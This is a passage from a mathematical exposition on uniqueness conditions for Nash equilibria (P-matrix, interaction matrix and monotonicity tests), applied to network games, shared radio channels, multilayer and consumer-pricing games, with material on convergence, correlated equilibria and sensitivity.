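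For quadratic costs, it is better to look for Rosen's weights directly. The condition is linear in the weights, so standard semidefinite programming software can search for them efficiently without discarding signs or directions. The interaction matrix is more useful when the costs are not quadratic and the modeller has only bounds on the second derivatives, or when the convergence of best responses matters as well as uniqueness.

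### The uniform P-matrix condition

If K is a box, the coordinate condition is enough for uniqueness, and we can build the interaction matrix with one row per coordinate instead of one per player. The proof is the same. In the four-variable game, this larger matrix has ones on the diagonal, and its only other non-zero entries are −|c| and −|e|. It is triangular when the coordinates are ordered x1, y1, x2, y2, so it is a P-matrix for every c and e, and the test now gives the exact answer.

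It still discards signs. For the three-player cycle, Γ has three entries equal to 4 and a spectral radius of 4, so the game fails the test even though its Jacobian is a P-matrix and its equilibrium is unique on every closed box. With −4 in place of 4 and strategies between −1 and 1, the interaction matrix would be the same, but the game would have three equilibria, with all players at −1, all at 0 or all at 1.

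Parise and Ozdaglar's uniform P-matrix condition keeps the signs. Let d be the total number of coordinates. Choose any d points of K, not necessarily different, and form a matrix B by taking its first row from the Jacobian at the first point, its second row from the Jacobian at the second point, and so on. The condition requires fixed positive numbers η and M such that, for every B formed in this way and every vector w, some diagonal matrix H with entries between 0 and M, all of them positive, satisfies

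⟨w, HBw⟩ ≥ η‖w‖².

As noted earlier, the rows come from different points because the mean value theorem may need a different point z_h for each F_h. For two points x and y with w = x − y, it gives

(F_h(x) − F_h(y))w_h = w_h(Bw)_h,

where row h of B is the h-th row of the Jacobian at z_h. If every product w_h(Bw)_h were below η‖w‖²/(dM), their weighted sum ⟨w, HBw⟩ would be below η‖w‖², which contradicts the condition. So at least one product reaches this level, and F is a uniform P-function with constant η/(dM).

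The upper limit M is essential because, without it, one could meet any η by multiplying H by a large enough number, even if the products became arbitrarily small somewhere in K.

When F is affine, all the rows come from the same matrix, and the condition holds exactly when that matrix is a P-matrix. Like the test based on Υ, the condition requires each player's cost to be strongly convex in that player's own strategy, as Arefizadeh and Nedić prove. Each player's block of second derivatives is symmetric, and a symmetric P-matrix is positive definite.

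Parise and Ozdaglar leave open whether the mixed rows are really necessary, or whether a uniform bound on the Jacobian at single points would also make F a uniform P-function. The existence and uniqueness of an equilibrium do not depend on the answer. Suppose that, for some κ > 0, every Jacobian A(x) satisfies

max over h of w_h(A(x)w)_h ≥ κ‖w‖² for all w.

For 0 < γ < κ, subtracting γI from A(x) lowers each product by at most γ‖w‖², so A(x) − γI is still a P-matrix at every point. By the Gale–Nikaido theorem, F(x) − γx is then a P-function on the box. F is therefore a strict P-function, and by Konnov and Volotskaya's theorem every closed box, bounded or not, has exactly one equilibrium. The mixed rows are needed only for finding the constant of a uniform P-function, for example to bound the distance to the equilibrium.

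### How much computation the tests need

Checking whether a general matrix is a P-matrix is hard. One zero or negative principal minor shows that a matrix is not a P-matrix, but a matrix with 30 rows has more than a billion principal minors. Coxson proved in 1994 that the problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that always settled it in polynomial time would prove that P = NP.

Testing the block condition exactly is in general at least as hard as testing the P-matrix condition, because the two are the same when every strategy is a single number and the costs are quadratic. The uniform P-matrix condition is even harder to check when the costs are not quadratic, since it involves infinitely many matrices. It is mainly useful for families of games whose structure supplies the diagonal matrices H, as in the ten-player example, where the weights 1/k_i supplied them.

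The off-diagonal entries of Υ are never positive, so Υ can be checked by solving one linear system instead of computing 2^N − 1 minors. A computer can solve this system quickly even with thousands of players.

Finding the α_i and β_ij, which are extreme values over the whole of K, is usually the harder part. Rough estimates are enough if the curvatures α_i are not overestimated and the cross-effects β_ij are not underestimated. Suppose that the matrix Υ′ built from such estimates passes with some positive vector u. Then every entry of Υu is at least as large as the corresponding entry of Υ′u, so Υ passes too.

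On an unbounded set, the cross-effects may have no finite bound. In the earlier two-player game with F = (x1 + x2³, x2), the cross-effect 3x2² grows without limit, so the test does not apply on the whole plane. The equilibrium is still unique on every closed box.

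## What do the conditions say about network games and shared communication channels?

In a network game, players affect each other only through the links of a network. The Jacobian of F then has a simple pattern, so we can check for a unique equilibrium by comparing the strength of the interaction with one number computed from the network.

### The network game and its three conditions

In Parise and Ozdaglar's model, all players choose vectors of the same length. Player i's cost depends on x^i and on a weighted sum of the other players' vectors,

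z^i = Σ_j G_ij x^j.

A matrix G describes the network. Its entry G_ij ≥ 0 is the influence of player j on player i, and G_ii = 0.

Let D^i be the matrix of second derivatives of J^i in player i's own strategy. Let the sensitivity matrix S^i contain the rates at which player i's gradient changes with z^i. Block (i, j) of the Jacobian is then G_ij·S^i. Let κ1 be the smallest eigenvalue of D^i and κ2 the largest norm of S^i, over all players and strategies.

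Each of Parise and Ozdaglar's three conditions has the form κ1 > κ2·w, where w is one of these measures of the network:

- the spectral norm of G, which is the largest factor by which G can stretch a vector,
- the largest row sum of G, which is the greatest total influence on any one player,
- the absolute value of the least eigenvalue of G, if G is symmetric.

| Measure w | Extra assumptions | What follows |
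|---|---|---|
| spectral norm | none | F is strongly monotone and passes the interaction matrix test |
| largest row sum | none | F passes the interaction matrix test |
| least eigenvalue | all players have the same sensitivity matrix, with a positive semidefinite symmetric part | F is strongly monotone |
| least eigenvalue | strategies are single numbers, and every sensitivity is at least some ν > 0 | F is a uniform P-function |

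The game in every row has exactly one equilibrium. In the first three rows, each player's strategy set can be any non-empty closed convex set. In the last row, each strategy set is an interval, so the joint strategy set is a box.

A game passes the interaction matrix test whenever κ2 times the spectral radius of G is below κ1. The spectral norm and the largest row sum are both upper bounds on the spectral radius, so the game also passes if κ2 times either of them is below κ1. If the spectral norm meets this condition, the game is also strongly monotone, because for any change w in all the strategies, own curvature adds at least κ1‖w‖² to the inner product of w with the Jacobian times w, and the cross-effects subtract at most κ2 times the spectral norm times ‖w‖².

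The least eigenvalue of G matters when players share a sensitivity matrix S. The cross-effects then contribute Σ G_ij⟨w^i, Sw^j⟩. Expanding w along perpendicular eigenvectors of G turns this sum into Σ λ_m⟨p_m, Sp_m⟩, where the λ_m are the eigenvalues and the vectors p_m have the same total squared length as w. If the symmetric part of S is positive semidefinite, only negative eigenvalues can lower the sum, by at most κ2 times the absolute value of the least eigenvalue.

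With single-number strategies, a positive sensitivity means that players do less when their neighbours do more, and economists call such strategies substitutes. A second equilibrium then tends to require a group that does more and a group that does less, with most links running between the two. Suppose that F^i = x^i + 0.6z^i, with strategies between −1 and 1. Four players in a ring, each linked to two neighbours, can alternate between 1 and −1, so the ring has several equilibria. If all four are linked to each other, they cannot be split so that every link runs between the groups, and the equilibrium is unique.

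When strategies are complements, meaning that players do more as their neighbours do more, the least-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar's example is a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Strategies are non-negative and F^i = x^i − z^i/(N − 1), where z^i is the sum of the other players' strategies. With more than two players, the condition holds, but every point where all players choose the same number is an equilibrium.

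### How much the choice of measure matters

For four players and links of weight 1, the measures are as follows:

| Network | Spectral norm | Largest row sum | Size of least eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete network | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ring with links in both directions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| asymmetric star | 1.73 | 1 | – |

In the asymmetric star, one player influences all the others, and there are no other influences. With N players, the network's spectral norm is √(N − 1), but its largest row sum stays at 1. In the complete network, the spectral norm and the largest row sum are both N − 1, while the least eigenvalue stays at −1. The spectral norm condition therefore becomes very restrictive in large networks of either kind.

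For symmetric networks, the least-eigenvalue condition is the weakest of the three and the row-sum condition is the strictest. For asymmetric networks, either the spectral norm or the largest row sum can be smaller. Reversing the arrows of the star, so that everyone else influences one player, leaves the spectral norm unchanged but raises the largest row sum to N − 1.

Parise and Ozdaglar use a star with six players to show that the row-sum condition does not imply monotonicity. With F^i = x^i + 0.9z^i, the row-sum condition holds because 0.9 < 1, so the game passes the interaction matrix test. But the symmetric part of the Jacobian has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.45√5 ≈ −0.006, so F is not monotone. The equilibrium would be unique at any interaction strength, because the central player's choice doesn't depend on the other players and determines their best responses.

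*Multi-planner intervention in network games with community structures* (2021) uses the interaction matrix test to show that several planners who intervene in a network reach a unique equilibrium. It also says that passing the test makes F strongly monotone, but the star is a counterexample. This error does not affect the uniqueness result, which needs only the block condition.

Parise and Ozdaglar also consider a network where one player influences the others much more strongly than anyone else does. Each player chooses one number, and F^i = x^i − δz^i − a_i with δ > 0. The network matrix has spectral norm 1.7437, which guarantees uniqueness for δ below 0.5735. Its largest row sum is 1.2, which extends the guarantee to δ below 0.8333.

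Neither number is necessarily the exact limit. For complements with these costs, the interaction matrix is the Jacobian, I − δG, which is a P-matrix exactly when δ times the spectral radius of G is below 1. By the theorem on linear complementarity problems, when strategies are non-negative, the equilibrium is unique for every choice of the a_i exactly when this same condition holds. A modeller who knows the whole network can therefore compute the spectral radius and get a condition at least as permissive as either norm gives.

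### Two activities and a budget

In Parise and Ozdaglar's two-activity game, each player divides effort between activities A and B, and has the cost

½(x_A² + x_B²) + βx_Ax_B − a_Ax_A − a_Bx_B − δ(x_Az_A + x_Bz_B) − μ(x_Az_B + x_Bz_A).

A positive β means that the two activities interfere with each other, as crime and education might. The parameter δ measures neighbours' influence within an activity, and μ measures their influence across activities. The values of β, a_A and a_B may differ between players, but δ and μ are the same for everyone.

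The own second derivatives have eigenvalues 1 + β and 1 − β, and the sensitivity matrix has norm |δ| + |μ|. So the equilibrium is unique if

1 − max|β| > (|δ| + |μ|)·w,

where the maximum is over the players and w is the spectral norm or the largest row sum. The condition allows any closed convex limits on each player's efforts, including a budget.

If δ is negative, |μ| < |δ| and the network is symmetric, w can be the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue. In a complete network of eleven people with links of weight 1, this raises the upper limit on |δ| + |μ| tenfold. According to Parise and Ozdaglar, with a single activity the conditions reduce to known ones, those of Ballester and colleagues for complements and of Bramoullé and colleagues for substitutes. Chen and colleagues had studied two activities without budgets, assuming δ was positive.

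When the condition fails, there can be several equilibria. Suppose two people have ten hours each, with G_12 = G_21 = 1, so all three measures are 1, and let β = 0.5, δ = 0.4, μ = −0.2 and a_A = a_B = 15. The condition fails because 0.5 is less than 0.6. Both people always use all ten hours. If one spends d more hours on A than on B, the other's best response is to spend 1.2d more hours on A than on B, up to the limit of 10. So there are three equilibria: both spend all their time on A, both spend it all on B, or both divide it evenly.

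If μ is 0.2 instead, the condition still fails because it depends only on |μ|, but the best response to a difference of d becomes 0.4d. F is then strongly monotone with constant 0.3, so the equilibrium is unique for any budgets.

Parise and Ozdaglar argue that the sign of μ should follow from the signs of δ and β. If a friend's crime encourages a person's own crime, and crime gets in the way of education, then the friend's crime should discourage that person's education, so μ should be negative when δ and β are positive. In that case, shifting time between the activities has both the least curvature and the strongest cross-effect, so for these two people the condition holds exactly when F is strongly monotone. The condition is too strict in the case μ = 0.2, which violates this sign rule.

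### Vector strategies with unequal sensitivities

The least-eigenvalue condition allows players who choose single numbers to have different sensitivities k_i. Dividing player i's row of the Jacobian by k_i leaves the symmetric matrix G as the matrix of cross-effects, as in the earlier ten-player example. If the k_i vary with the strategies, the weights 1/k_i vary too, and fixed weights may not exist, but the uniform P-matrix condition still holds.

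When strategies are vectors, one would have to multiply player i's gradient by the inverse of the matrix S^i. Unlike a positive weight, a matrix can change the gradient's direction, so the new inequality can have different solutions. Parise and Ozdaglar left open whether the least-eigenvalue condition still implies any of the three properties (strong monotonicity, uniform block P or uniform P) in this case. Later work does not seem to address this question.

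A game with three players shows that none of them follows in general. The players are all linked to each other with weight 1, so the least eigenvalue is −1, and each has own curvature 1. Let

F^i = (x_A^i − 0.9z_B^i, x_B^i + 0.9z_A^i) for players 1 and 2,

F^3 = (x_A^3 + 0.9z_B^3, x_B^3 − 0.9z_A^3).

Every sensitivity matrix has norm 0.9 and a symmetric part of zero. The least-eigenvalue condition holds because 1 > 0.9. If all players shared one of these two matrices, F would be strongly monotone.

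Suppose that players 1 and 2 can engage only in activity A and player 3 only in activity B, at levels between −1 and 1. Players 1 and 2 each respond best by choosing 0.9 times player 3's level. Player 3's best response is 0.9 times the sum of their levels, or the nearest limit if that falls outside the range. There are three equilibria: all players choose 0, players 1 and 2 choose 0.9 while player 3 chooses 1, or players 1 and 2 choose −0.9 while player 3 chooses −1. The joint strategy set is a box because the unused activities are fixed at zero. On a box, the coordinate condition would allow at most one equilibrium, so even that condition fails here.

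Requiring the sensitivity matrices to be symmetric does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. For example, suppose there are ten players, all linked to each other, with own curvature 1. Five engage only in A and have the sensitivity matrix 0.18 times the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4). The other five engage only in B, and their matrix is the same with the two activities exchanged. Both matrices have eigenvalues 0 and 0.9. If everyone else is at level 1, a player has four neighbours in the same activity and five in the other. Without a limit on levels, the player's best response would be 0.18(2·5 − 4) = 1.08, so an upper limit of 1 binds. If levels range from −1 to 1, it is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to be at −1, for everyone to be at 0, or for everyone to be at 1.

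If the players' matrices are positive multiples k_iS of one matrix S with a positive semidefinite symmetric part, there is still a unique equilibrium on every product of non-empty closed convex sets. This follows from dividing by the numbers k_i, as it does for single-number strategies. In the two-activity game with negative δ, the result covers people who respond to their neighbours with different strengths, as long as μ/δ is the same for everyone and |μ| ≤ |δ|.

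### Sharing a communication channel

Scutari and colleagues describe a game in which each player is a radio link, made up of a transmitter and its receiver. All the links use the same m subchannels, which may be frequency bands. Link i chooses its power p_i(k) in each subchannel k, and wants to maximise its data rate

r_i = Σ_k log(1 + h_ii(k)p_i(k) / (σ_i(k) + Σ_(j≠i) h_ij(k)p_j(k))).

Here h_ij(k) is the strength of the channel from transmitter j to receiver i in subchannel k, and σ_i(k) is the noise power. Signals from the other links act as additional noise.

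Each link i has a total power budget P_i, so Σ_k p_i(k) ≤ P_i, and each p_i(k) lies between zero and a cap. If the budget can bind, it cuts a corner off the box that the caps define. The strategy set is then not a box, so the coordinate condition does not guarantee uniqueness.

Let Γ be the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and

Γ_ij = max over k of h_ij(k)/h_ii(k)

elsewhere. Scutari and colleagues collect the known results in one theorem. An equilibrium always exists, and it is unique if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. It is also unique if, for every subchannel, the matrix of ratios h_ij(k)/h_ii(k), with ones on its diagonal, is positive definite.

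Both tests are conditions from the earlier sections, applied to a simpler game with the same equilibria. Let I_i(k) be the noise and interference at receiver i in subchannel k, divided by h_ii(k). A little more power there raises the link's rate by 1/(p_i(k) + I_i(k)) per unit of power. Link i therefore adds power wherever p_i(k) + I_i(k) is lowest, which brings this sum to a common level in all the subchannels where no limit binds. Engineers call this waterfilling. A link that uses as much power as its limits allow would choose the same powers if it instead minimized ½Σ_k(p_i(k) + I_i(k))².

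With these quadratic costs, link i's gradient on channel k is p_i(k) + I_i(k). The cost therefore has curvature 1 in the link's own power, and the cross-effects are the ratios h_ij(k)/h_ii(k). The interaction matrix is I − Γ, so the test on Γ is the interaction matrix test. The test on the matrices of ratios is the test for strong monotonicity.

Suppose two links, each with a power budget of 1, share two subchannels with equal noise, and every cross-ratio is 2. In one equilibrium each link divides its power evenly, and in two others each link has a subchannel to itself. If every cross-ratio is a instead, the spectral radius of Γ is a, and the equilibrium is unique exactly when a < 1.

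The tests are less exact when interference differs between subchannels. Suppose link 2 interferes with link 1 only in subchannel 1, with ratio c, and link 1 interferes with link 2 only in subchannel 2, with ratio e. If we number link 2's subchannels in the opposite order, the simplified game is the four-variable game with added linear terms, so the limits found earlier for that game apply. With c = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, the links fail both published tests, but we can still prove that the equilibrium is unique by using Rosen's weights.

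The budgets matter once ce reaches 4. For example, let c = e = 3 and let each link have a budget of 1. Suppose each link's noise, divided by its own channel strength, is 1 in the subchannel where the other link disturbs it and 2.5 in the other subchannel. There are again three equilibria: both links divide their power evenly, both use only their quieter subchannel, or both use only their noisier one.

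Scutari and colleagues warn that the condition on Γ may be too restrictive in practice, since some real channels produce several equilibria. They also add limits on the interference each link may cause to licensed users of the spectrum. These limits weight power differently across subchannels, so maximizing the rate and minimizing the quadratic cost can lead to different choices. The simplified game then no longer has the same equilibria, so they turn to general variational inequality methods. They also treat transmitters with several antennas, whose strategies are complex positive semidefinite matrices.

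### Players who act in several layers

In *United We Fall*, Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh (2024) study multilayer games, in which players interact over two networks at once and make a separate choice in each. A firm might choose how much to invest in cybersecurity in one network and how much information about threats to share in the other. In each network, a player's best response is a target level minus the spillovers from other players, or zero if the difference is negative.

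The equilibria solve a linear complementarity problem with the matrix I + G, where G now contains the spillovers within and between layers and may have negative entries. Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh therefore use the coordinate condition that I + G is a P-matrix. This is correct if no firm's effort in one layer affects its own benefit in the other. Otherwise, their formula omits a term from the best response.

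If spillovers between layers go in only one direction, say from information sharing to security, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique exactly when each layer on its own is guaranteed a unique equilibrium. The strength of the spillovers between layers doesn't matter, because I + G is block triangular and each of its principal minors is a product of principal minors from the two layers.

The four-variable game has this form, with x1 and y1 in one layer and x2 and y2 in the other. If we add a small effect of x1 on player 2's choice of y2, the equilibrium may no longer be unique once this effect reaches 1/c, for positive c. A shared budget for the two choices can also destroy uniqueness, as it did in the game with c = e = 4. The theorem therefore does not cover a firm that pays for security and information sharing from the same budget.

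Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh also consider spillovers in both directions between layers, where efforts within each layer are complements. The equilibrium is unique if each layer has a unique equilibrium by itself and, for each layer, the product of the norm of (I + G)⁻¹ and the norm of the spillovers into that layer is below 1, where G is the layer's matrix.

Their multiplex games instead give each player a single choice that has effects through both networks. The game's matrix is a weighted average of the two networks' matrices, and it may not be a P-matrix even if both of them are. In their example, firm 2 affects firm 1 with strength 4 in the first network and 0 in the second, while firm 1 affects firm 2 with strengths 0.2 and 1. Each network alone gives a unique equilibrium. With equal weights, the strengths become 2 and 0.6, the determinant is −0.2, and the game has two equilibria, each with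 only one firm making an effort. This cannot happen if both matrices are symmetric, because symmetric P-matrices are positive definite, and so is their average.

### Pricing for consumers who influence each other

A monopolist who sets a separate price for each consumer cannot predict what they will buy, or the resulting revenue, if those prices allow several equilibria. Bracale and Michailidis (2026), in *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities*, model consumers who each choose one quantity, x_i. Consumer i's cost is a convex function h_i(x_i) minus x_i times a term that depends on the price and on δΣ_j g_ij x_j. The influences g_ij can be positive or negative, since some people want what others buy and some avoid it.

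Let μ_i be a positive lower bound on the curvature of h_i, and let D be the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries μ_i. Bracale and Michailidis prove uniqueness under either of two conditions. Their contraction condition requires the spectral radius of the matrix with entries δ|g_ij|/μ_i to be below 1, which is the interaction matrix test. Their variational condition requires the symmetric part of D − δG to be positive definite, which makes F strongly monotone.

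As in the four-variable game, neither condition implies the other. Bracale and Michailidis show this with an example of two consumers. If only one consumer influences the other, the contraction condition holds however strong the influence is, while the variational condition holds only if the influence is weak enough. If the influences are equal and opposite, the reverse is true. The two conditions are equivalent when G is symmetric and has no negative entries.

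The coordinate condition is enough in both cases because each consumer chooses a single number from an interval. If D − δG is a P-matrix, then F is a uniform P-function, because each component F_i is the i-th component of (D − δG)x plus a non-decreasing function of x_i alone. If the h_i are also differentiable and the intervals are closed, the equilibrium is unique at every price.

This condition is strictly weaker than both of Bracale and Michailidis's conditions. For example, suppose three consumers in a cycle each buy less when the next one buys more, with h_i(x) = ½x² and δg_ij = −4 for that neighbour. This is the three-player cycle with different linear terms, so the game has exactly one equilibrium although it fails both of their conditions.

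## Do players reach the unique equilibrium, and how does it respond to change?

Even if a game has a unique equilibrium, its players may never reach it. The uniqueness theorems concern only the points where no player wants to change strategy. They don't establish where players go from any other point, whether a mediator could steer them to a different outcome, how far the equilibrium shifts when a cost changes, or how long a computer takes to find it.

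### When repeated best responses converge

Suppose players keep switching to a best response to the strategies they last observed. If the game passes the interaction matrix test, they converge to the equilibrium from any starting point.

To see why, let B^i(x) be player i's best response when the others play their parts of x. Compare the responses p = B^i(x) and q = B^i(y) to two different points. Adding the first-order conditions for p and q, and using the bounds α_i on own curvature and β_ij on cross-effects, gives

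α_i‖p − q‖² ≤ Σ_(j≠i) β_ij‖x^j − y^j‖ · ‖p − q‖.

So the response moves by at most Σ_(j≠i) (β_ij/α_i)‖x^j − y^j‖. In a game that passes the test, some positive numbers u_i satisfy Σ_(j≠i) β_ij u_j < α_i u_i for every player. Measure the distance between x and y by the largest of the ratios ‖x^i − y^i‖/u_i. One round of best responses then multiplies this distance by at most

δ = max over i of Σ_(j≠i) β_ij u_j / (α_i u_i),

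which is below 1. Parise and Ozdaglar call this property a block contraction and credit the result to Scutari and colleagues.

In the four-variable game with c = 6 and e = 0.1, a change of 1 in y2 can move player 1's best response by 6, so the ordinary distance can grow. But with the weights u = (8, 1), each round shrinks the weighted distance to at most 0.8 of its previous value.

Players can also move one at a time, or react to old information. Suppose everyone updates at least once in every T periods and uses information at most T periods old. If everyone stays within weighted distance D of the equilibrium from some date on, then T periods later players are using only information from that date or later, and every new update is within δD of the equilibrium. After another T periods everyone has updated, so all players are within δD. Scutari and colleagues present their proof for such uncoordinated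 updating as the first for general games with convex costs. They prefer best responses to projection steps because selfish users have no reason to follow a projection rule unless an authority imposes it, and because projection methods usually converge slowly.

In the continuous version, each player moves towards their best response at a speed equal to the remaining distance, so that dx^i/dt = B^i(x) − x^i. The player farthest from the equilibrium, at weighted distance D, has a best response within δD of the equilibrium, so D shrinks at a proportional rate of at least 1 − δ.

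### Strong monotonicity and the timing of moves

Strong monotonicity guarantees less, and how much less depends on the timing. Parise and Ozdaglar compare three kinds of game:

| | Strongly convex potential | Strongly monotone F | Passes the interaction matrix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous adjustment | converges | converges if own costs are quadratic | converges |
| Players take turns | converges | may not converge | converges |
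| All players move at once | may not converge | may not converge | converges |

Their example for the last row has four players with non-negative strategies, and F^i is x^i − 1 plus half the sum of the other players' strategies. F is strongly monotone with constant ½, the game has a potential, and everyone plays 0.4 in equilibrium. But if all four start at 0 and best-respond simultaneously, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If they moved only halfway to their best responses each time, they would go from 0 to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, converging to 0.4.

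The players also reach the equilibrium in this game if they take turns, because every move lowers the potential. This fails if player 1 instead wants to do more when the others do more, with F^1 equal to x^1 − 1 minus 1.5 times the sum of the others' choices. F is still strongly monotone with constant ½, but the game no longer has a potential. Starting from 0, player 1 chooses 1 and the others choose ½, ¼ and ⅛ in turn. Player 1 then jumps to about 2.31, the others drop to 0, player 1 returns to 1, and the cycle repeats.

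The continuous case is different because small steps cannot overshoot. Suppose that each player's cost is ½‖x^i‖² plus a term that is linear in x^i. The joint best response B(x) is then the projection of x − F(x) onto K. Let d = B(x) − x, and let

V(x) = −⟨F(x), d⟩ − ½‖d‖².

The projection rule gives ⟨F(x), d⟩ ≤ −‖d‖², so V is at least ½‖d‖² and is zero only at the equilibrium. If A is the Jacobian of F at x, V changes along the path at the rate

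⟨F(x), d⟩ + ‖d‖² − ⟨d, Ad⟩.

The first two terms add up to at most zero, and strong monotonicity makes the last product at least α‖d‖². V therefore keeps falling until d is zero. Parise and Ozdaglar prove this for any strongly convex quadratic own cost.

Rosen's weights don't change any player's best response, so the theorem also covers games where the weights make F strongly monotone, such as the four-variable game with |ce| below 4.

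### A unique equilibrium that players move away from

The P-property alone does not guarantee convergence in continuous or discrete time. In the three-player cycle, F^i = x^i + 4x^(i+1), and the origin is the only equilibrium on any closed box that contains it. As long as no limit binds, player i's best response is −4x^(i+1), so the continuous dynamics are dx/dt = −F(x). This linear system has eigenvalues −5 and 1 ± 3.46i. Deviations in which all three players deviate by the same amount correspond to the eigenvalue −5 and die out. All other deviations spiral outwards and grow like e^t.

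If strategies must lie between −1 and 1, they cannot diverge to infinity, but they do not converge unless all three players start at the same number. A path that converges must end at an equilibrium, and only paths that start this way reach the origin, the unique equilibrium.

With a cross-effect k > 0 instead of 4, the pair of complex eigenvalues has real part k/2 − 1. Continuous adjustment therefore returns play to the origin exactly when k is below 2, which is also the limit for Rosen's weights. If all players move at once, deviations can change by a factor of k per round. If they take turns, player 2's deviation is multiplied by −k³ every two rounds. Both discrete versions converge only when k is below 1, which is also the limit for the interaction matrix test.

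This kind of instability requires non-real eigenvalues, because every real eigenvalue of a P-matrix is positive. Parise and Ozdaglar use this fact for network games with a symmetric network, quadratic own costs and single-number strategies that are substitutes, where the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all real. If the Jacobian is a P-matrix at the equilibrium, continuous adjustment returns the players to it after a small disturbance, provided F^i is non-zero for every player whose strategy is at a bound.

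### Correlated equilibria

A mediator can also lead players away from a unique Nash equilibrium. Suppose the mediator draws a point x at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and recommends to each player their own part of x without showing them the rest. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their recommendation, given what they can infer from it about the other players' recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the draw is always the same.

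In the three-player cycle with strategies between −1 and 1, suppose the mediator recommends +1 or −1 to each player, choosing with equal probability among the six assignments that don't give all three players the same number. A player told +1 knows that three assignments remain. The next player has +1 in one of them and −1 in the other two, an average of −1/3. The expected cost of playing x is then ½x² − (4/3)x, which falls until x = 4/3, so the best feasible choice is +1. By symmetry, a player told −1 also follows the recommendation.

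Each player's expected cost under this lottery is −5/6, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium. All three would prefer the lottery, so the unique Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction if the players have any way to coordinate.

Strict monotonicity rules out such lotteries on bounded strategy sets. Let X be the random recommendation and x̄ a Nash equilibrium. Player i could ignore the mediator and always play x̄^i, but that does not pay, and at x̄ it does not pay to move towards any X^i. Adding the two first-order conditions shows that the average of

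⟨F^i(X) − F^i(x̄), X^i − x̄^i⟩

over the draws is at most zero for every player. If F is strictly monotone, the sum over the players is positive whenever X differs from x̄, so X must always equal x̄. The same argument works with Rosen's weights.

It does not work with the block P condition, which guarantees only that some player has a positive product in each draw. That player can differ from draw to draw, so every player's average can be negative. In the lottery above, each average is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

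Other correlated equilibria appear once the cross-effect k reaches 2. The mediator can draw the three recommended numbers uniformly from an ellipsoid (a flat disc when k = 2), shaped so that each player, on seeing their own number, expects the next player's to be −1/k times their own. The player's best response to that expectation is the recommended number.

### How far the equilibrium moves when costs change

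As well as making the equilibrium unique, the uniform block P condition limits how far it can move when costs change.

Suppose that the costs depend on a vector of parameters θ, and that no player's F^i changes by more than L times the change in θ. Let x̄ be the equilibrium at θ̄, where F is a uniform block P-function with constant η, and let x be any equilibrium at θ. For each player, the equilibrium conditions at the two points give

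⟨F^i(x̄, θ̄) − F^i(x, θ), x̄^i − x^i⟩ ≤ 0.

Adding and subtracting F^i(x, θ̄) turns this into

⟨F^i(x̄, θ̄) − F^i(x, θ̄), x̄^i − x^i⟩ ≤ ⟨F^i(x, θ) − F^i(x, θ̄), x̄^i − x^i⟩ ≤ L‖θ − θ̄‖ · ‖x − x̄‖.

For some player, the left-hand side is at least η‖x − x̄‖². Dividing by η‖x − x̄‖ gives

‖x − x̄‖ ≤ (L/η)‖θ − θ̄‖.

Parise and Ozdaglar prove this bound, which extends Dafermos's 1988 result for strongly monotone maps. Only the original game has to satisfy the block condition. The changed game may have several equilibria, but the bound holds for each one. If the strategy sets are bounded, a similar inequality covers changes in the network.

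The bound can be very loose. In the four-variable game with c = 6 and e = 0.1, the interaction matrix gives η ≈ 0.0104, so the bound allows the equilibrium to move by up to 96 when F changes by a length of 1. If player 2's second activity becomes more attractive by 1 and no limits bind, y2 rises by 1 and x1 falls by 6, so the equilibrium moves by about 6.1.

Without the uniform condition, a small change in a parameter can move the equilibrium by a much larger amount. A single player with cost ¼x⁴ − θx chooses the cube root of θ, so raising θ from 0 to 0.001 moves the choice from 0 to 0.1.

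#### Which way players move

Suppose each player receives a subsidy s^i per unit of x^i, which subtracts s^i from F^i. In a strongly monotone game, whenever a change in subsidies moves the equilibrium, the inner product of the two changes is positive, so on the whole players do more of what has become cheaper.

The block condition guarantees only that at least one player responds in this way. In the three-player cycle without limits on the strategies, subsidies of (5, −7, 2) move the equilibrium from the origin to (1, 1, −2). Player 2 does more despite a tax of 7, and player 3 does less despite a subsidy of 2. Han and Pang, in *Continuous Selections of Solutions to Parametric Variational Inequalities*, state that under the uniform block P condition the solution is a co-coercive function of a constant shift of F. Co-coercivity in the usual sense would make the inner product of subsidies and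 responses non-negative, but here it is 5 − 7 − 4 = −6. For each shift, the property holds for at least one player, which is enough for the Lipschitz bound.

Han and Pang study continuity because of games in which leaders move first and anticipate their followers' equilibrium. The leaders' problem is hard to handle if that equilibrium jumps. For example, a follower who minimizes θx over x from 0 to 1 chooses 1 when θ is negative and 0 when it is positive, and is indifferent at θ = 0. For monotone problems whose objectives and constraints can both change, Han and Pang show that a choice of solution can be continuous at a given problem only if that problem has exactly one solution.

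#### When the response has a derivative

An equilibrium that moves continuously can still have kinks. The earlier player with cost ½(x_A² + x_B²) − 8x_A − 6x_B chooses (6, 4) when limited to ten hours. Raising the 8 by a small t shifts t/2 hours from B to A, and lowering it by t shifts t/2 hours from A to B, so the response has a derivative. With fourteen hours, exactly what the unconstrained choice uses, raising the 8 by t still shifts t/2 hours from B to A, but lowering it by t cuts x_A by t and leaves x_B unchanged. The response has a kink there because the budget binds when the 8 rises but not when it falls.

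For strategy sets defined by linear constraints, Parise and Ozdaglar list three conditions that, together with smooth costs, ensure a derivative:

- The symmetric part of the Jacobian of F is positive definite at the equilibrium.
- The constraints that bind there are linearly independent.
- Every binding inequality has a positive multiplier, which fails with exactly fourteen hours.

To compute the derivative, let V be the Jacobian of F in x, and let the columns of Z be a basis for the moves that keep the binding constraints binding. The rate of change of the equilibrium is then

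−Z(ZᵀVZ)⁻¹Zᵀ ∂F/∂θ.

The first condition is stronger than necessary. The formula requires ZᵀVZ to be invertible, which the uniform block P condition guarantees on sets with an interior. For example, the three-player cycle fails the first condition, but its equilibrium is still a linear function of the subsidies when there are no limits.

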